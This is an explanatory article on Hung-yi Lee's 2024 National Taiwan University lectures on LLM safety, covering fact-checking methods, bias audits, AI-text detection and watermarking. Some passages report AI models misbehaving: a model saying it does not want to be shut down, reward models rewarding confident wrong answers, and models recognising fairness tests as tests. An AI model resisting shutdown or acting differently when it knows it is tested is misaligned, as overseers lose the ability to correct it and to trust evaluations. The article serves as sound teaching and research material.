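# Hung-yi Lee's 2024 lecture on the safety of large language models

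## The course of spring 2024 and the plan of the lecture

Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅) teaches machine learning at National Taiwan University. On 10 and 17 May 2024, Lee gave a two-part lecture in Mandarin on the safety of large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The two parts are lectures 13 and 14 in the online series for a semester course, "Introduction to Generative AI" (生成式人工智慧導論). Lee also does research on LLMs. In 2023, Lee and Cheng-Han Chiang showed that an LLM given marking criteria and a piece of writing can reach judgements close to those of human experts. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the teaching team then used this idea in the course.

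### A first course in AI

The course began with a conversation after a machine learning class in spring 2023, which Lee recounts in the introductory slides, *生成式人工智慧導論*. Someone asked how to make a machine sort articles by subject. Lee started to give the standard answer, which is to collect labelled examples and train a classifier on them, and then asked why the person wanted to know. When the person said it was for a start-up, Lee recommended just using ChatGPT instead.

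If anyone can build an AI application by writing an instruction, people need to know when a ready-made model is enough and when they must train their own. Lee therefore aimed the course at students who had already tried ChatGPT and wanted to know how such systems work. In the slides, he compares generative AI to stage magic and promises to explain how the tricks are done.

Students needed no earlier course in AI, no mathematics and no programming. Sessions ran on Friday afternoons from 2:20 to 4:20, and Lee booked the hall for most of another hour to answer questions. The university opened the course to its College of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science and its College of Liberal Arts. According to NTU Highlights' *Unveiling Generative AI*, the university hoped that students would apply what they learned in their own fields. Chiang and colleagues put the final enrolment at 1,028,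 with about 80% from electrical engineering and computer science and most of the rest from Liberal Arts. The class mixed future engineers with people who may never have written code, which probably explains why the lecture relies on everyday examples and simplified diagrams. Students could use ChatGPT for their ten homeworks, and the teaching team had GPT-4 mark six of them. Lee used this arrangement as an example in the session of 17 May.

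Lee recorded the sessions for the university's learning platform and put the slides on a public website. The videos are also in a YouTube playlist, which people outside the university have worked through. *2024 Hung-yi Lee*, a set of English notes on the whole series, links to the playlist, though its writer reports having had no time for the homework. *生成式人工智慧課導論學習筆記* (2024) summarises the lectures on training in traditional Chinese. *【李宏毅-生成式AI】Spring 2024, HW7:Understanding what AI is thinking* explains the seventh homework in simplified characters, the script used in mainland China. These notes are good evidence that the course reached a wider audience, but they don't show how large that audience was.

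Safety has also remained a topic in later coursework. 董, 陳 and 許 (2026) adapted a 2025 homework into *ML 2026 Spring HW1 LLM Malicious Instruction Defense*, in which students defend a model against malicious instructions.

### How a language model writes

Lee describes an LLM as a player of a word-chain game (文字接龍). The model receives an unfinished text and predicts the next token. A token is a word or part of a word, and is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. National Taiwan University's *今日的語言模型是如何做文字接龍的*, the slide deck for lecture 10, includes examples of the model's training data. In one, the input is the first three characters of the Chinese term for "artificial intelligence" and the output is the fourth. In another, the input is the first line of a famous Tang poem without its last character.

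The prediction is a list of probabilities. Lee's slides from 2025, *一堂課搞懂生成式人工智慧的原理* ("The principles of generative AI in one class"), show a model that has just read the characters for "artificial". It gives a probability of 0.5 to the character that begins "intelligence", 0.2 to the one that begins "respiration", and almost nothing to the thousands of others. The program then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

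Because of the dice, the same question can get different replies. Asked for the highest mountain in Taiwan, a model may write "Yushan", "It is Yushan" or "The answer is Yushan". Lee says it will hardly ever write "sandwich", because the first character of that word has a tiny probability at that point. Only likelihood keeps the answer sensible. No step checks the sentence against the facts, so the model can produce a false continuation that looks likely as easily as a true one. The lecture's first question starts from this problem. The probabilities also matter for the third question, because whoever runs the model can shift them slightly to leave a hidden pattern in the text.

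### How it learns to answer

The probabilities come from a function with an enormous number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training is the search for good values, and Lee divides it into three stages.

During pre-training, the model is trained to predict the next token in vast amounts of text, most of it from the internet, with very little human help. It learns grammar and a good deal about the world, but not how to hold a conversation. In 2025 slides hosted by National Taiwan University, Lee calls a model at this stage unusable and gives an example from Llama 2, a model whose parameters Meta released. When asked what machine learning is, the pre-trained version gives a definition and then repeats it.

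The next stage is instruction fine-tuning, in which people write questions together with the answers they want. The samples in National Taiwan University's *大型語言模型的成長史*, the deck for lecture 7, include a question about Taiwan's highest mountain, the question "Who are you?" (answer: "I am an AI"), and a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, for which the answer begins "I can't teach you". The model thus learns to refuse in the same way it learns the mountain's name, by imitating text. This is relevant to the part of the safety lecture about people who try to talk a model out of its refusals.

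Human-written answers are expensive, so there are never many of them, and a model can fit a small set of examples with a silly rule. Lee's example is a model that answers "Yushan" whenever the question contains the word "most", which fits the training sample about mountains perfectly. Pre-training protects against this because the model starts fine-tuning with parameters that already encode far richer rules, and fine-tuning changes them only a little.

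Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes last. In this stage, people judge answers instead of writing them. If the model produces both "Yushan" and "Who will tell me?", a person prefers the first, and training makes that answer more probable and the other less probable. Judging still takes time, so developers train a second program, a reward model, to imitate the human judges, and the LLM learns from its scores. Lee calls the reward model a "virtual human" and warns in the lecture 8 slides, hosted by National Taiwan University, that learning too much from it does harm.

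One example on those slides uses the question of which mountain is the highest in the world. The answer "I don't know the answer to this question" gets a low score and becomes less likely, while "the Himalayas" gets a high score and becomes more likely, even though the Himalayas are a mountain range. This is only a teaching example, and Lee may not have intended the implication, but feedback of this kind would push a model towards answering whether or not it knows.

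### Risk in the earlier lectures

Lee had raised the subject of harm long before May. In Lecture 2, he explained that harm became a concern with generative models because they can produce any text, including swearing, plagiarism and discrimination, whereas a classifier can only choose from a fixed set of options. The National Taiwan University slides for that lecture, *今日的生成式人工智慧厲害在哪裡*, also include a trick that drew harmful output from GPT-3.5 but failed on the newer GPT-4.

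RLHF needs judges who can recognize a good answer, and in Lecture 8, on 12 April, Lee asked what "good" means, under the slide heading "Helpfulness vs Safety". On the wifi question, a judge who cares only about helpfulness would reward clear instructions for the break-in, while a judge who cares only about safety would reward the refusal. The second judge would also be content with a model that refused nearly everything. Somebody has to decide how to trade helpfulness against safety, and the mathematics of training does not settle it. *生成式人工智慧課導論學習筆記* lists two further difficulties from the lecture, that judges bring their own prejudices and that some questions are beyond any human judge.

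Lecture 11, on 3 May, dealt with what goes on inside a language model. According to the public notes *李宏毅_生成式導論 2024_第11講:大型語言模型在「想」什麼呢?*, Lee told language models they were about to be shut down and looked at their replies. The note-taker found the reply from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, a little too human.

For an explanation, Lee turned to a 2023 paper, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which estimates which training texts most influenced a given output. The model in that study answered a threat of shutdown by saying it enjoyed living and learning, and added, "I still do not desire to be shut down." According to Scientific American, the sources behind the reply included Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which humans abandon the computer Hal, and a story about a man dying in the desert. The researchers also tried the prompt in Korean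 and Turkish. According to the notes, the smallest model showed no link between its sources for these languages and those for English, while the largest model drew heavily on the same sources across languages.

This is fairly good evidence that the model's plea came from fiction, and a reason to doubt that it expresses a wish. But a model with control over other software could still act out such a story, and the consequences would not depend on its source.

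In *大型語言模型在「想」什麼呢？*, the National Taiwan University deck for lecture 11, Lee presented self-explanation as the easy way to understand an LLM, since it can talk, but closed with a warning that what a model says about itself may not be trustworthy. According to the notes, this is because a person's hint can sway a model's answer without the model showing any awareness of it. The lecture also included a method that doesn't rely on the model's own explanations. Researchers feed the model true and false statements, such as that the earth circles the sun or that ice sinks in water, and record the numbers each produces inside the network. They then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart and test it on new statements. Lee calls this a "lie detector". It works only for people with access to the model's internals, which the makers of GPT-4 and Gemini do not provide.

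Lecture 12, on how to test models, took place on 10 May, just before the safety lecture. Under a heading about whether a language model would stop at nothing to reach its goal, Lee gives the example of the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which has models play text adventure games and records both the points they win and the harm they do along the way. He presents it among tests of ability, such as multiple-choice exams and chess puzzles. The last slide of National Taiwan University's *語言模型能力檢定* covers safety, which it describes in terms of models that make things up, fall for tricks, show bias or plagiarise.

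### The four questions

Lee's February schedule put a session on evaluation and ethics on 12 April and one on speech generation on 10 May. The account of training took up the 12 April session instead, evaluation moved to 10 May, and "ethical issues" became a separate lecture that continued into the following week.

Lee's National Taiwan University slide deck for 10 May, *大型語言模型的各種安全性議題* ("Various safety issues of large language models"), opens with an outline of four topics. The first three are what to do if LLMs still say wrong things, whether they have built-in biases, and whether an LLM wrote a given sentence. The fourth is that LLMs can be scammed too. Lee spent the rest of 10 May on the first three and all of 17 May on the fourth, under the English name "Prompt Hacking", his umbrella term for tricking a model through its input.

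Below the outline, Lee states that the lecture's main purpose is to point out that the problems exist, and refers anyone who wants detailed solutions to the papers cited on the slides. Lee discusses only whether bias exists, not which biases ought to be corrected for fairness. In a disclaimer, Lee adds that the examples are for teaching and are not meant to harm any group. Lee also notes that the real methods for watermarks, the hidden patterns that make a model's text recognisable later, are more complicated than the version on the slide.

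These limits suit two afternoons with a thousand students, many of them new to the field. They also mean that a slide often has only a diagram and a reference to the paper containing the evidence, so the strength of Lee's case varies with the strength of those papers. The slides for 17 May, which National Taiwan University hosts, include working tricks against GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. Lee says at the start that he wants to make people aware of the problem and that the course does not encourage anyone to try the tricks.

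## 10 May 2024: false statements and bias

### Repair after the event

Lee opened with a hallucination from GPT-4, meaning a false or invented statement that the model presented as fact. He advised against using a language model as a search engine (*2024 Hung-yi Lee*).

Lee proposes checking the model's output for mistakes rather than trying to prevent them. He describes this with the Chinese idiom 亡羊補牢, "mending the pen after the sheep are lost", which usually means that the repair is still worth making. The English notes translate it as locking the stable door after the horse has bolted, which suggests that the repair comes too late. In the diagram on National Taiwan University's slides, the output passes through a row of checks before it reaches the user. One check is for factual errors and another is for harmful words, and Lee leaves space for more.

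Lee gives Google's chatbot Gemini as an everyday example of fact-checking. It can mark which statements in an answer have related information on the web and which do not. These marks help a reader decide what to look up, but they are a weak test of truth, because a popular mistake will have plenty of related pages and a true statement about an obscure person may have none.

### Checking claim by claim

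A long answer usually mixes true and false statements. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted more than four separate facts in the average ChatGPT sentence and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Their method therefore scores facts instead of sentences. A model splits the text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. A person or a second model then checks each fact against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of facts that the source supports. If a biography contains ten facts and Wikipedia supports nine of them, its FActScore is 90%.

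Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check them. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, scored 42.5% and ChatGPT scored 58.3%. PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, scored only 71.5%. Some of its errors were copying mistakes. For example, it called a baseball player a league's pitcher of the year, but Wikipedia lists the player as pitcher of the week.

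The pattern of errors may help explain why models hallucinate. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that the facts people usually mention first, such as nationality and profession, are the most common in the training data. Early errors may also lead to later ones. Both explanations are consistent with how a language model predicts each token from the text so far.

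These scores are for models from 2023 and do not show how often current ones hallucinate. The method is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same steps and assumptions. One assumption is that every fact counts equally, so a wrong date of death lowers the score by the same amount as a wrong hobby. The score also does not account for what a text leaves out, so a model can do well by saying very little.

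Wikipedia is not much help with a computer program or a sum. Chern, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *FacTool*, let the checker choose a tool to suit the task. Their system works in five steps:

1. It extracts the claims from the answer.
2. It turns each claim into a query.
3. It sends the query to a tool.
4. It collects the evidence that comes back.
5. It decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

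The tool is Google Search for general knowledge, a Python interpreter for code and arithmetic, and Google Scholar for academic references.

The value of an outside tool is clearest in checking references. ChatGPT's answers to 100 research questions contained 186 references, and only 33 of them were correct. When GPT-4 judged these references by its own reasoning, it was right 45% of the time. FacTool, using GPT-4 with Google Scholar, was right 98% of the time. This is relevant to Lee's suggestion in lecture 4 that users ask a model to check its own answers.

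FacTool's advantage over self-checking was much smaller on general knowledge, at 84% against 80%. With the weaker ChatGPT as judge, FacTool did slightly worse than self-checking. In one case, ChatGPT rejected the claim that modern fortune cookies were invented in the United States on the grounds that a man in San Francisco had created them. FacTool checks a solution's arithmetic but not its reasoning. In one word problem, every second glass cost 60% of the full price. ChatGPT's solution used the full price for every glass, and FacTool accepted it because the multiplication was correct.

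### True claims that mislead together

FActScore and FacTool both check claims one at a time. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed that a text can pass all these checks and still be false. They asked Llama-13b-chat, a chat version of Llama 2, for a biography of Dick Hanley. It wrote that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia covers two Dick Hanleys, a swimmer who was born in 1936 and a man from American football who died in 1970. The biography describes a man who never existed, but its FActScore is 100% because each claim has support.

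The corrected measure, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that an ordinary reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits the group and checks the whole group against that page alone. Suppose a biography of Hanley contains ten claims, of which six fit the swimmer, three fit the footballer and one fits neither. The FActScore is 90%, because Wikipedia supports nine of the claims on one page or another, but the D-FActScore is 60%, because only six are true of the swimmer.

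Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that belong to more than one person on Wikipedia. For each name, they gave the models five relevant passages and told them to use nothing else. Human checkers scored 100 biographies from each of three models. Llama-13b-chat scored 94.8% on FActScore but only 78.4% on D-FActScore, while ChatGPT scored 98.3% and 92.1%. Llama scored higher than Tulu, another open model, on the older FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which raises FActScore even when the sentences describe different people.

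This is a problem for any system that looks things up before answering, even if its sources are good. However, D-FActScore only catches mixed-up identities. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but one doesn't cause the other, and neither score would detect the error. The automatic version of D-FActScore also scores too high, giving Llama 86.4% where the human checkers gave it 78.4%.

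### Swapping one word

Lee's basic test for bias compares a model's replies to "My boyfriend ignores me" and "My girlfriend ignores me". On the slide, the model replies "He's really awful!" to the first message and "It's nothing" to the second. A sentiment scorer, a program that rates how positive a text is, gives the first reply 0 and the second 0.5, and the difference of 0.5 is the measure of bias.

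A single pair proves little, because even the same message can get different replies, so the test needs many sentences and many runs. It also measures only tone, so two replies could be equally warm while one gives much worse advice. The gap also does not show which reply is wrong. Perhaps the model should sympathise with both users, or be slower to condemn the boyfriend. Lee leaves these questions aside, since the lecture is only about whether bias exists.

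Writing good test sentences by hand is slow, so Lee next describes a way to automate the search. A second model acts as a red team, which means that it looks on purpose for inputs that make the first model behave badly. It learns by reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, but the reward is the sentiment gap instead of a human judgement. If *x* is a test sentence, *y* is the reply to it and *ŷ* is the reply after the gendered words are swapped, the reward is

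r(x) = |S(y) − S(ŷ)|

where S is the sentiment score. The red-team model writes sentences, receives a higher reward for those that produce a larger gap, and gradually learns to write more like them.

Lee helped to develop this method. In *Learning from Red Teaming*, Su, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used GPT-2-Medium, a small and old model, as the attacker. They trained it on 4,800 test sentences from ChatGPT, then rewarded it for widening the gap. A penalty for straying too far from its starting point kept it from producing the same kind of sentence over and over. One of the sentences it found was "Isn't it great that the lady always gets paid less than the guys?" Alpaca, a small open model, disagreed with this sentence but agreed that it was great when a gentleman earned less than the gals.

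The table gives the average gap for each target model, first with ordinary test sentences and then with sentences from the trained attacker. The last two columns show two attempts to shrink the gap by changing the prompt.

| Target model | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning | With an instruction to avoid bias | With five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.162 | 0.335 | 0.214 | 0.110 |
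| ChatGPT | 0.187 | 0.455 | 0.445 | 0.325 |
| GPT-4 | 0.186 | 0.469 | 0.379 | 0.273 |

The three models show similar gaps on ordinary sentences. After training, the attacker program wrote sentences that produced gaps more than twice as large, with the largest in GPT-4, the most advanced of the three. These figures are averages over sentences designed to produce large gaps, so they do not describe a normal conversation. Su and colleagues ran the GPT-4 test only once because of its cost.

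All three models gave more positive replies to the female versions. Su and colleagues think this may be because the models often objected to a stereotype about women but not to the same remark about men.

### Names on résumés

As evidence from outside the laboratory, Lee showed a test that Bloomberg had published earlier in 2024. According to the method quoted in Lerner's *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, the reporters wrote eight nearly identical résumés for each of four jobs. They gave each résumé a name typical of one of eight groups: men and women who were Black, White, Hispanic or Asian. They then shuffled the résumés and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rank them, 1,000 times for each job. A ranker that ignored names would put each group first about 12.5% of the time.

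According to the summary in Online Journalism Awards' *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, GPT ranked Asian women first for a financial analyst job more than twice as often as Black men. It preferred women for a human resources job. For a software engineering job, it ranked Black women first 11% of the time, which was 36% less often than the group ranked first most often. FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) quotes Bloomberg's own warning that the test simplifies how companies hire.

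Lerner, who writes for a company that runs practice job interviews, objected that Bloomberg had not tested whether chance could explain the differences. In her recalculation, GPT-3.5 showed a statistically significant bias for the analyst and human resources jobs but not for the other two, and GPT-4 showed none for any job. Her own table does not support her claim that the data contain "no evidence of racial bias". Her result for software engineers on GPT-3.5 is also hard to reconcile with the published figures. If 11% is 36% below the best group's rate, that group came first about 17% of the time, a rate that chance would very rarely produce in 1,000 rankings. The evidence of bias is good for GPT-3.5 in at least two of the jobs, but weak for GPT-4.

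Newer tests suggest the bias has changed direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications that were identical except for the name, and asked whether the applicant should get a phone screening, yes or no. GPT-3.5 answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no clear gap or favoured the Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. Most of the later models also favoured women, whereas GPT-3.5 had favoured men. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender. GPT-3.5 is the only earlier model in this comparison, so the change may be less general than it looks.

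VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment by other researchers that had a different design and a different result. They randomly assigned experience, education and skills to about 361,000 invented résumés. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, favoured women overall but disadvantaged Black men.

Measured bias may depend as much on the design of the test as on the model. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent more than 40,000 requests to five recent models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was about as large as any effect of race or gender they measured.

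Vohra and Ravikiran also found a problem with tests like Bloomberg's, which show a model several near-identical applications side by side. When they ran such a test and allowed ties, the models ranked the candidates equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. Passing such a test is therefore very little evidence of how a current model would treat real applicants, whose résumés differ. Tests that only swap names also miss bias triggered by other clues to who somebody is. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work in which models made racist decisions from a person's dialect alone.

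### Jobs and pronouns

The next example in the lecture is about occupational stereotypes. Textio, a company that sells software for writing workplace feedback, asked ChatGPT to write feedback for employees without stating their gender, and counted the pronouns. In Textio's *ChatGPT writes performance feedback* (2023), kindergarten teachers were always "she", and nurses were "she" nine times out of ten. Personality had a weaker effect. When the employee was "confident", ChatGPT used neutral pronouns 60% of the time, male pronouns 30% and female pronouns 10%.

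Textio then stated the employee's gender in 150 prompts. More than 80% of the results were substantially the same, but feedback for women was about 15% longer, and most of the extra words were criticism.

The pronoun result is easy to believe, because a model that continues text with the most likely words will tend to repeat patterns in its training data. The exact figures call for more caution, because Textio sells a competing product and some of its prompts, such as the one for a "bubbly receptionist", already hint at a gender.

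### Political leanings

Lee also showed 8values, an online political questionnaire, and results from Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). Rozado gave 11 questionnaires to 24 chatbots, ten times each. Most of the questionnaires placed most of the models left of centre, but the Nolan Test classed most of them as centrist.

Rozado's prompts pushed the models to choose one of the permitted answers, and GPT-3.5 then matched each reply to an option. If a reply was unusable, the program repeated the question, up to ten times. About a third of GPT-4's replies were unusable, mostly because it replied that it had no political preferences. GPT-4's score therefore excludes many replies in which it declined to take a side.

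Critics have since focused on this gap between answering a questionnaire and doing a task. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) objects that the usual tests are abstract and were designed for people. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested the objection with Swiss politics. On a 75-question survey that members of parliament had also answered, 66 models agreed most with the left. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real referendums, and their votes were closest to the recommendations of two centre and centre-right parties. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with the voting records of US legislators and likewise found most models fairly moderate.

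However, the left-leaning result also appears outside questionnaires. For *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado asked chatbots for policy recommendations, and GPT-4o-mini judged most of these to be left-leaning. GPT-4o-mini is itself a language model, so its own leanings may have affected the result. The fairest reading is that chatbots often sound left of centre on general principles, but that this is a poor guide to their position on a particular law.

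The source of the leaning is less clear. Rozado's first study found no leaning in base models, which have had only pre-training, but he called the result inconclusive because so many of their answers were incoherent. In the later study, base models also gave mostly left-leaning recommendations, though the leaning was weaker than in the chatbots. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a weak signal in base models, mostly in the same direction as in the finished models. This suggests that the leaning starts in the pre-training text and that later training strengthens it.

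### Four places to reduce bias

For remedies, Lee refers students to a survey, *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), which sorts the methods by the stage at which they act. The student's notes list four stages:

- **Pre-processing** changes what goes into the model. Developers can add a copy of each training sentence with the gendered words swapped, so that "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" appear equally often.
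- **In-training** methods change how the model learns, for example by adding a penalty when its answers depend on gender.
- **Intra-processing** leaves the trained model's learning alone and changes how it generates text, for example by lowering the probability of certain tokens.
- **Post-processing** rewrites the finished answer, much like the filters in the first part of the lecture.

People who use a model through a company's website or programming interface cannot retrain it, so they cannot use most of these methods, but they can still change the prompt. Su and colleagues placed five of the attacker's sentences, each with a fair reply, before the user's message. As the table shows, this worked better than telling the model to avoid bias, which had almost no effect on ChatGPT.

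Correcting a bias can also produce the opposite bias. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts after pre-training caused the shift from favouring White-sounding names to favouring Black-sounding ones, and they consider both preferences unfair.

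## 10 May 2024: recognising machine-written text

Lee's third question was whether a language model wrote a given sentence. National Taiwan University's slides show two ways to tell, which are to look for a measurable property that differs between human and machine text, or to train a classifier on examples of both. The slide describes this as 並不容易 ("not easy").

### Measuring a difference

A language model builds its text from tokens that it rates as likely, so its wording suits its own probabilities unusually well. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, turned this into a test. (This Lee is Yoonho Lee of Stanford University.) To check whether a particular model wrote a passage, their program takes four steps:

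1. It blanks out random pairs of neighbouring words until 15% of the text is gone, and a second model fills the gaps. Repeating this gives up to 100 slightly different versions.
2. It runs the suspected model over the original and every version, and adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities. The total, log p, shows how likely the model finds each text.
3. It subtracts the average for the versions from the figure for the original: d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃), where x is the original and x̃ a version.
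4. It divides d by the spread of the versions' scores and flags the passage if the result is above a threshold.

If the model wrote the passage, almost any change makes it less probable under the model, so d is large. Changes to human writing usually have mixed effects, some raising the probability and others lowering it, so d stays near zero.

Mitchell and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine-written passage a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector reaches 1. On fake news from GPT-NeoX, an open model, DetectGPT reached 0.95, while the best earlier method of its kind reached 0.81. Its AUROC stayed above 0.8 even after another model replaced nearly a quarter of the text. Step 2 is the weak point because the program needs the suspected model's probabilities, which were not available for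 ChatGPT, and using another model's probabilities made the results worse. Scoring 100 versions of every passage also takes a lot of computation.

DNA-GPT can work without probabilities. It cuts a text in half, gives a model the first half and compares the model's new ending with the real one, according to *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025). If the two endings share many runs of words, a model probably wrote the original. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) reports poor results for DNA-GPT unless the settings kept the writing model close to its most likely tokens, although the study did not use the method quite as intended. With looser settings, chance has more influence on the wording, so even two endings by the same model may have little in common.

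The third measure on the slide is intrinsic dimension. In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023), Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues used a separate network to turn each token into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. A passage becomes a cloud of points, and its intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the cloud spreads. Human text averaged about 9 in several alphabetic languages and about 7 in Chinese, and machine text was about 1.5 lower in each language. A cut-off of 8, chosen for English, would therefore flag much of what people write in Chinese. *Counter Turing Test (CT²)* (2024) puts the intrinsic dimension of Hindi text at 6 to 7, so the same problem would arise there.

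Researchers are still looking for better measures. *DWT-Fusion* (2026) uses wavelets, a tool from signal processing, to find patterns at several scales in a text. Older measures still have difficulty with imitation. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) tested detectors on text in the style of particular authors. In one set of tests, *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a quicker successor to DetectGPT, averaged 33 points, less than half the score of another method, Lastde.

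### Why it is "not easy"

A trained classifier can detect machine-written text without access to the model that generated it, but it learns patterns specific to its training examples. Mitchell and colleagues found that OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-2 text did about as well as DetectGPT on English news but failed completely on German.

Lee cites two papers for the verdict on the slide. The first, *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023), tested 14 tools in the spring of 2023. Nine researchers supplied six documents each, so the team knew where every text came from. The table gives the average share of documents that the tools classified clearly and correctly.

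| Kind of text | Correct |
|---|---|
| Human, written in English | 94% |
| Human, machine-translated into English | 69% |
| ChatGPT, unedited | 66% |
| ChatGPT, then edited by hand | 30% |
| ChatGPT, then paraphrased by a program | 15% |

Turnitin, which many universities use, came first with 76%. Content at Scale came last with 33%. It classified all the human documents correctly but caught none of the ChatGPT texts.

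False accusations were rarer than misses. The tools wrongly pointed to AI in 2.4% of checks on English originals and 11.1% of checks on translated texts. At the lower rate, they would wrongly flag about 25 honest students on every assignment in a class the size of Lee's. GPT Zero wrongly flagged half of the human documents. Turnitin flagged none, but there were only 18 human documents, and a tool that wrongly flags one human text in ten would still clear 18 in a row about 15% of the time.

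These figures are for 2023 tools, and newer versions may do better. Weber-Wulff and colleagues also objected that detectors, however accurate, give only a percentage, which an accused student has no way to contest, whereas a plagiarism report shows the source the student may have copied. They concluded that universities should not use the tools they tested.

In the second paper, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argue that the difficulty will outlast any particular tool. Their theorem limits every possible detector by the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is 0 if people and the model produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. The limit is

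AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

When the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text is 0.2, even the best detector reaches an AUROC of only 0.68, which is too low for classroom use. A detector's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the TV, so catching 90% of machine texts while flagging 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89. At that distance, the two kinds of text hardly overlap.

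The theorem is sound, but the forecast that detection will get harder also depends on better models writing more like people. Sadasivan and colleagues support this assumption with GPT-2, whose larger versions came closer to human web text on a simplified measure. Mitchell and colleagues doubt it because DetectGPT did well even on the largest public models, and they suspect that training such as RLHF may move a model's writing away from human writing. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports another objection, that the argument leaves out how much text the detector has to work with. A difference too small to notice in one paragraph can become clear over a hundred. A teacher may therefore have no reliable way to test one short answer, even though someone with thousands of texts can still learn a lot about them as a group.

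### Counting adjectives in peer reviews

Lee's next example concerns a very large group of texts, the reviews researchers write of papers submitted to scientific conferences. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of this text ChatGPT had written. They did not judge individual reviews because they considered such judgements too unstable. OpenAI had withdrawn its classifier in 2023 over its low accuracy, which Weber-Wulff and colleagues had measured at 54%.

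Liang and colleagues started with reviews from before ChatGPT's release. They then gave a language model papers and the reviewers' instructions, and collected the reviews it wrote. For each adjective, they counted how many sentences contained it in the human set and in the machine set. They treated the new reviews as a mixture,

(1 − α)P + αQ

where P is the human pattern, Q the machine pattern and α the unknown machine share. Suppose an adjective appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and 21 of every 1,000 machine sentences. If it appears in 3 of every 1,000 new sentences, this word alone suggests that α is 10%. The real method combines all the adjectives and picks the α that makes the observed reviews most probable. On test mixtures with a known share, its error was below 2.4 percentage points.

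| Reviews | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR (machine learning) | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL (robot learning) | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP (language processing) | no data | 16.9% |

The percentages are shares of sentences, not of reviews. The first column predates ChatGPT, so it gives an idea of the method's background error. Liang and colleagues found no significant rise in the Nature portfolio journals, which cover many sciences. At ICLR 2024, "meticulous" became 34.7 times as likely to appear in a sentence, "intricate" 11.2 times and "commendable" 9.8 times.

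On one slide, Lee asks whether reviewers had only used ChatGPT to correct their grammar. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT proofread old human reviews, and the estimate rose only slightly. When they reduced reviews to outlines and had a model expand them again, the method counted the results as machine text. Proofreading therefore can't explain the figures, but reviewers using ChatGPT to expand their notes could. The method can't distinguish a reviewer who read the paper closely and had ChatGPT write up the notes from one who left the judgement to ChatGPT. In the second case, instructions hidden in the paper could also sway that judgement.

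The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted in the last three days before a deadline. It was also higher among reviewers who reported low confidence and among those who replied less to the papers' authors. These are only correlations, and a busy reviewer might have replied less anyway.

The method also has to be kept up to date. If people pick up the adjectives typical of ChatGPT, it will count their sentences as machine text, and it may miss text from a model that uses different words. Liang and colleagues advise users to build the machine set with the model that writers were probably using at the time. Their figures describe reviews written in 2023 and do not indicate the share of machine text in 2026.

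### Red and green tokens

All these methods look for traces that a model leaves by accident, whereas the model's operator adds a watermark on purpose. In Lee's simplified version, the operator divides all tokens into a red and a green group. The program makes green tokens slightly more likely at odd positions and red tokens slightly more likely at even ones. A reader notices nothing, but someone who knows the groups can check whether the colours alternate more often than they would by chance.

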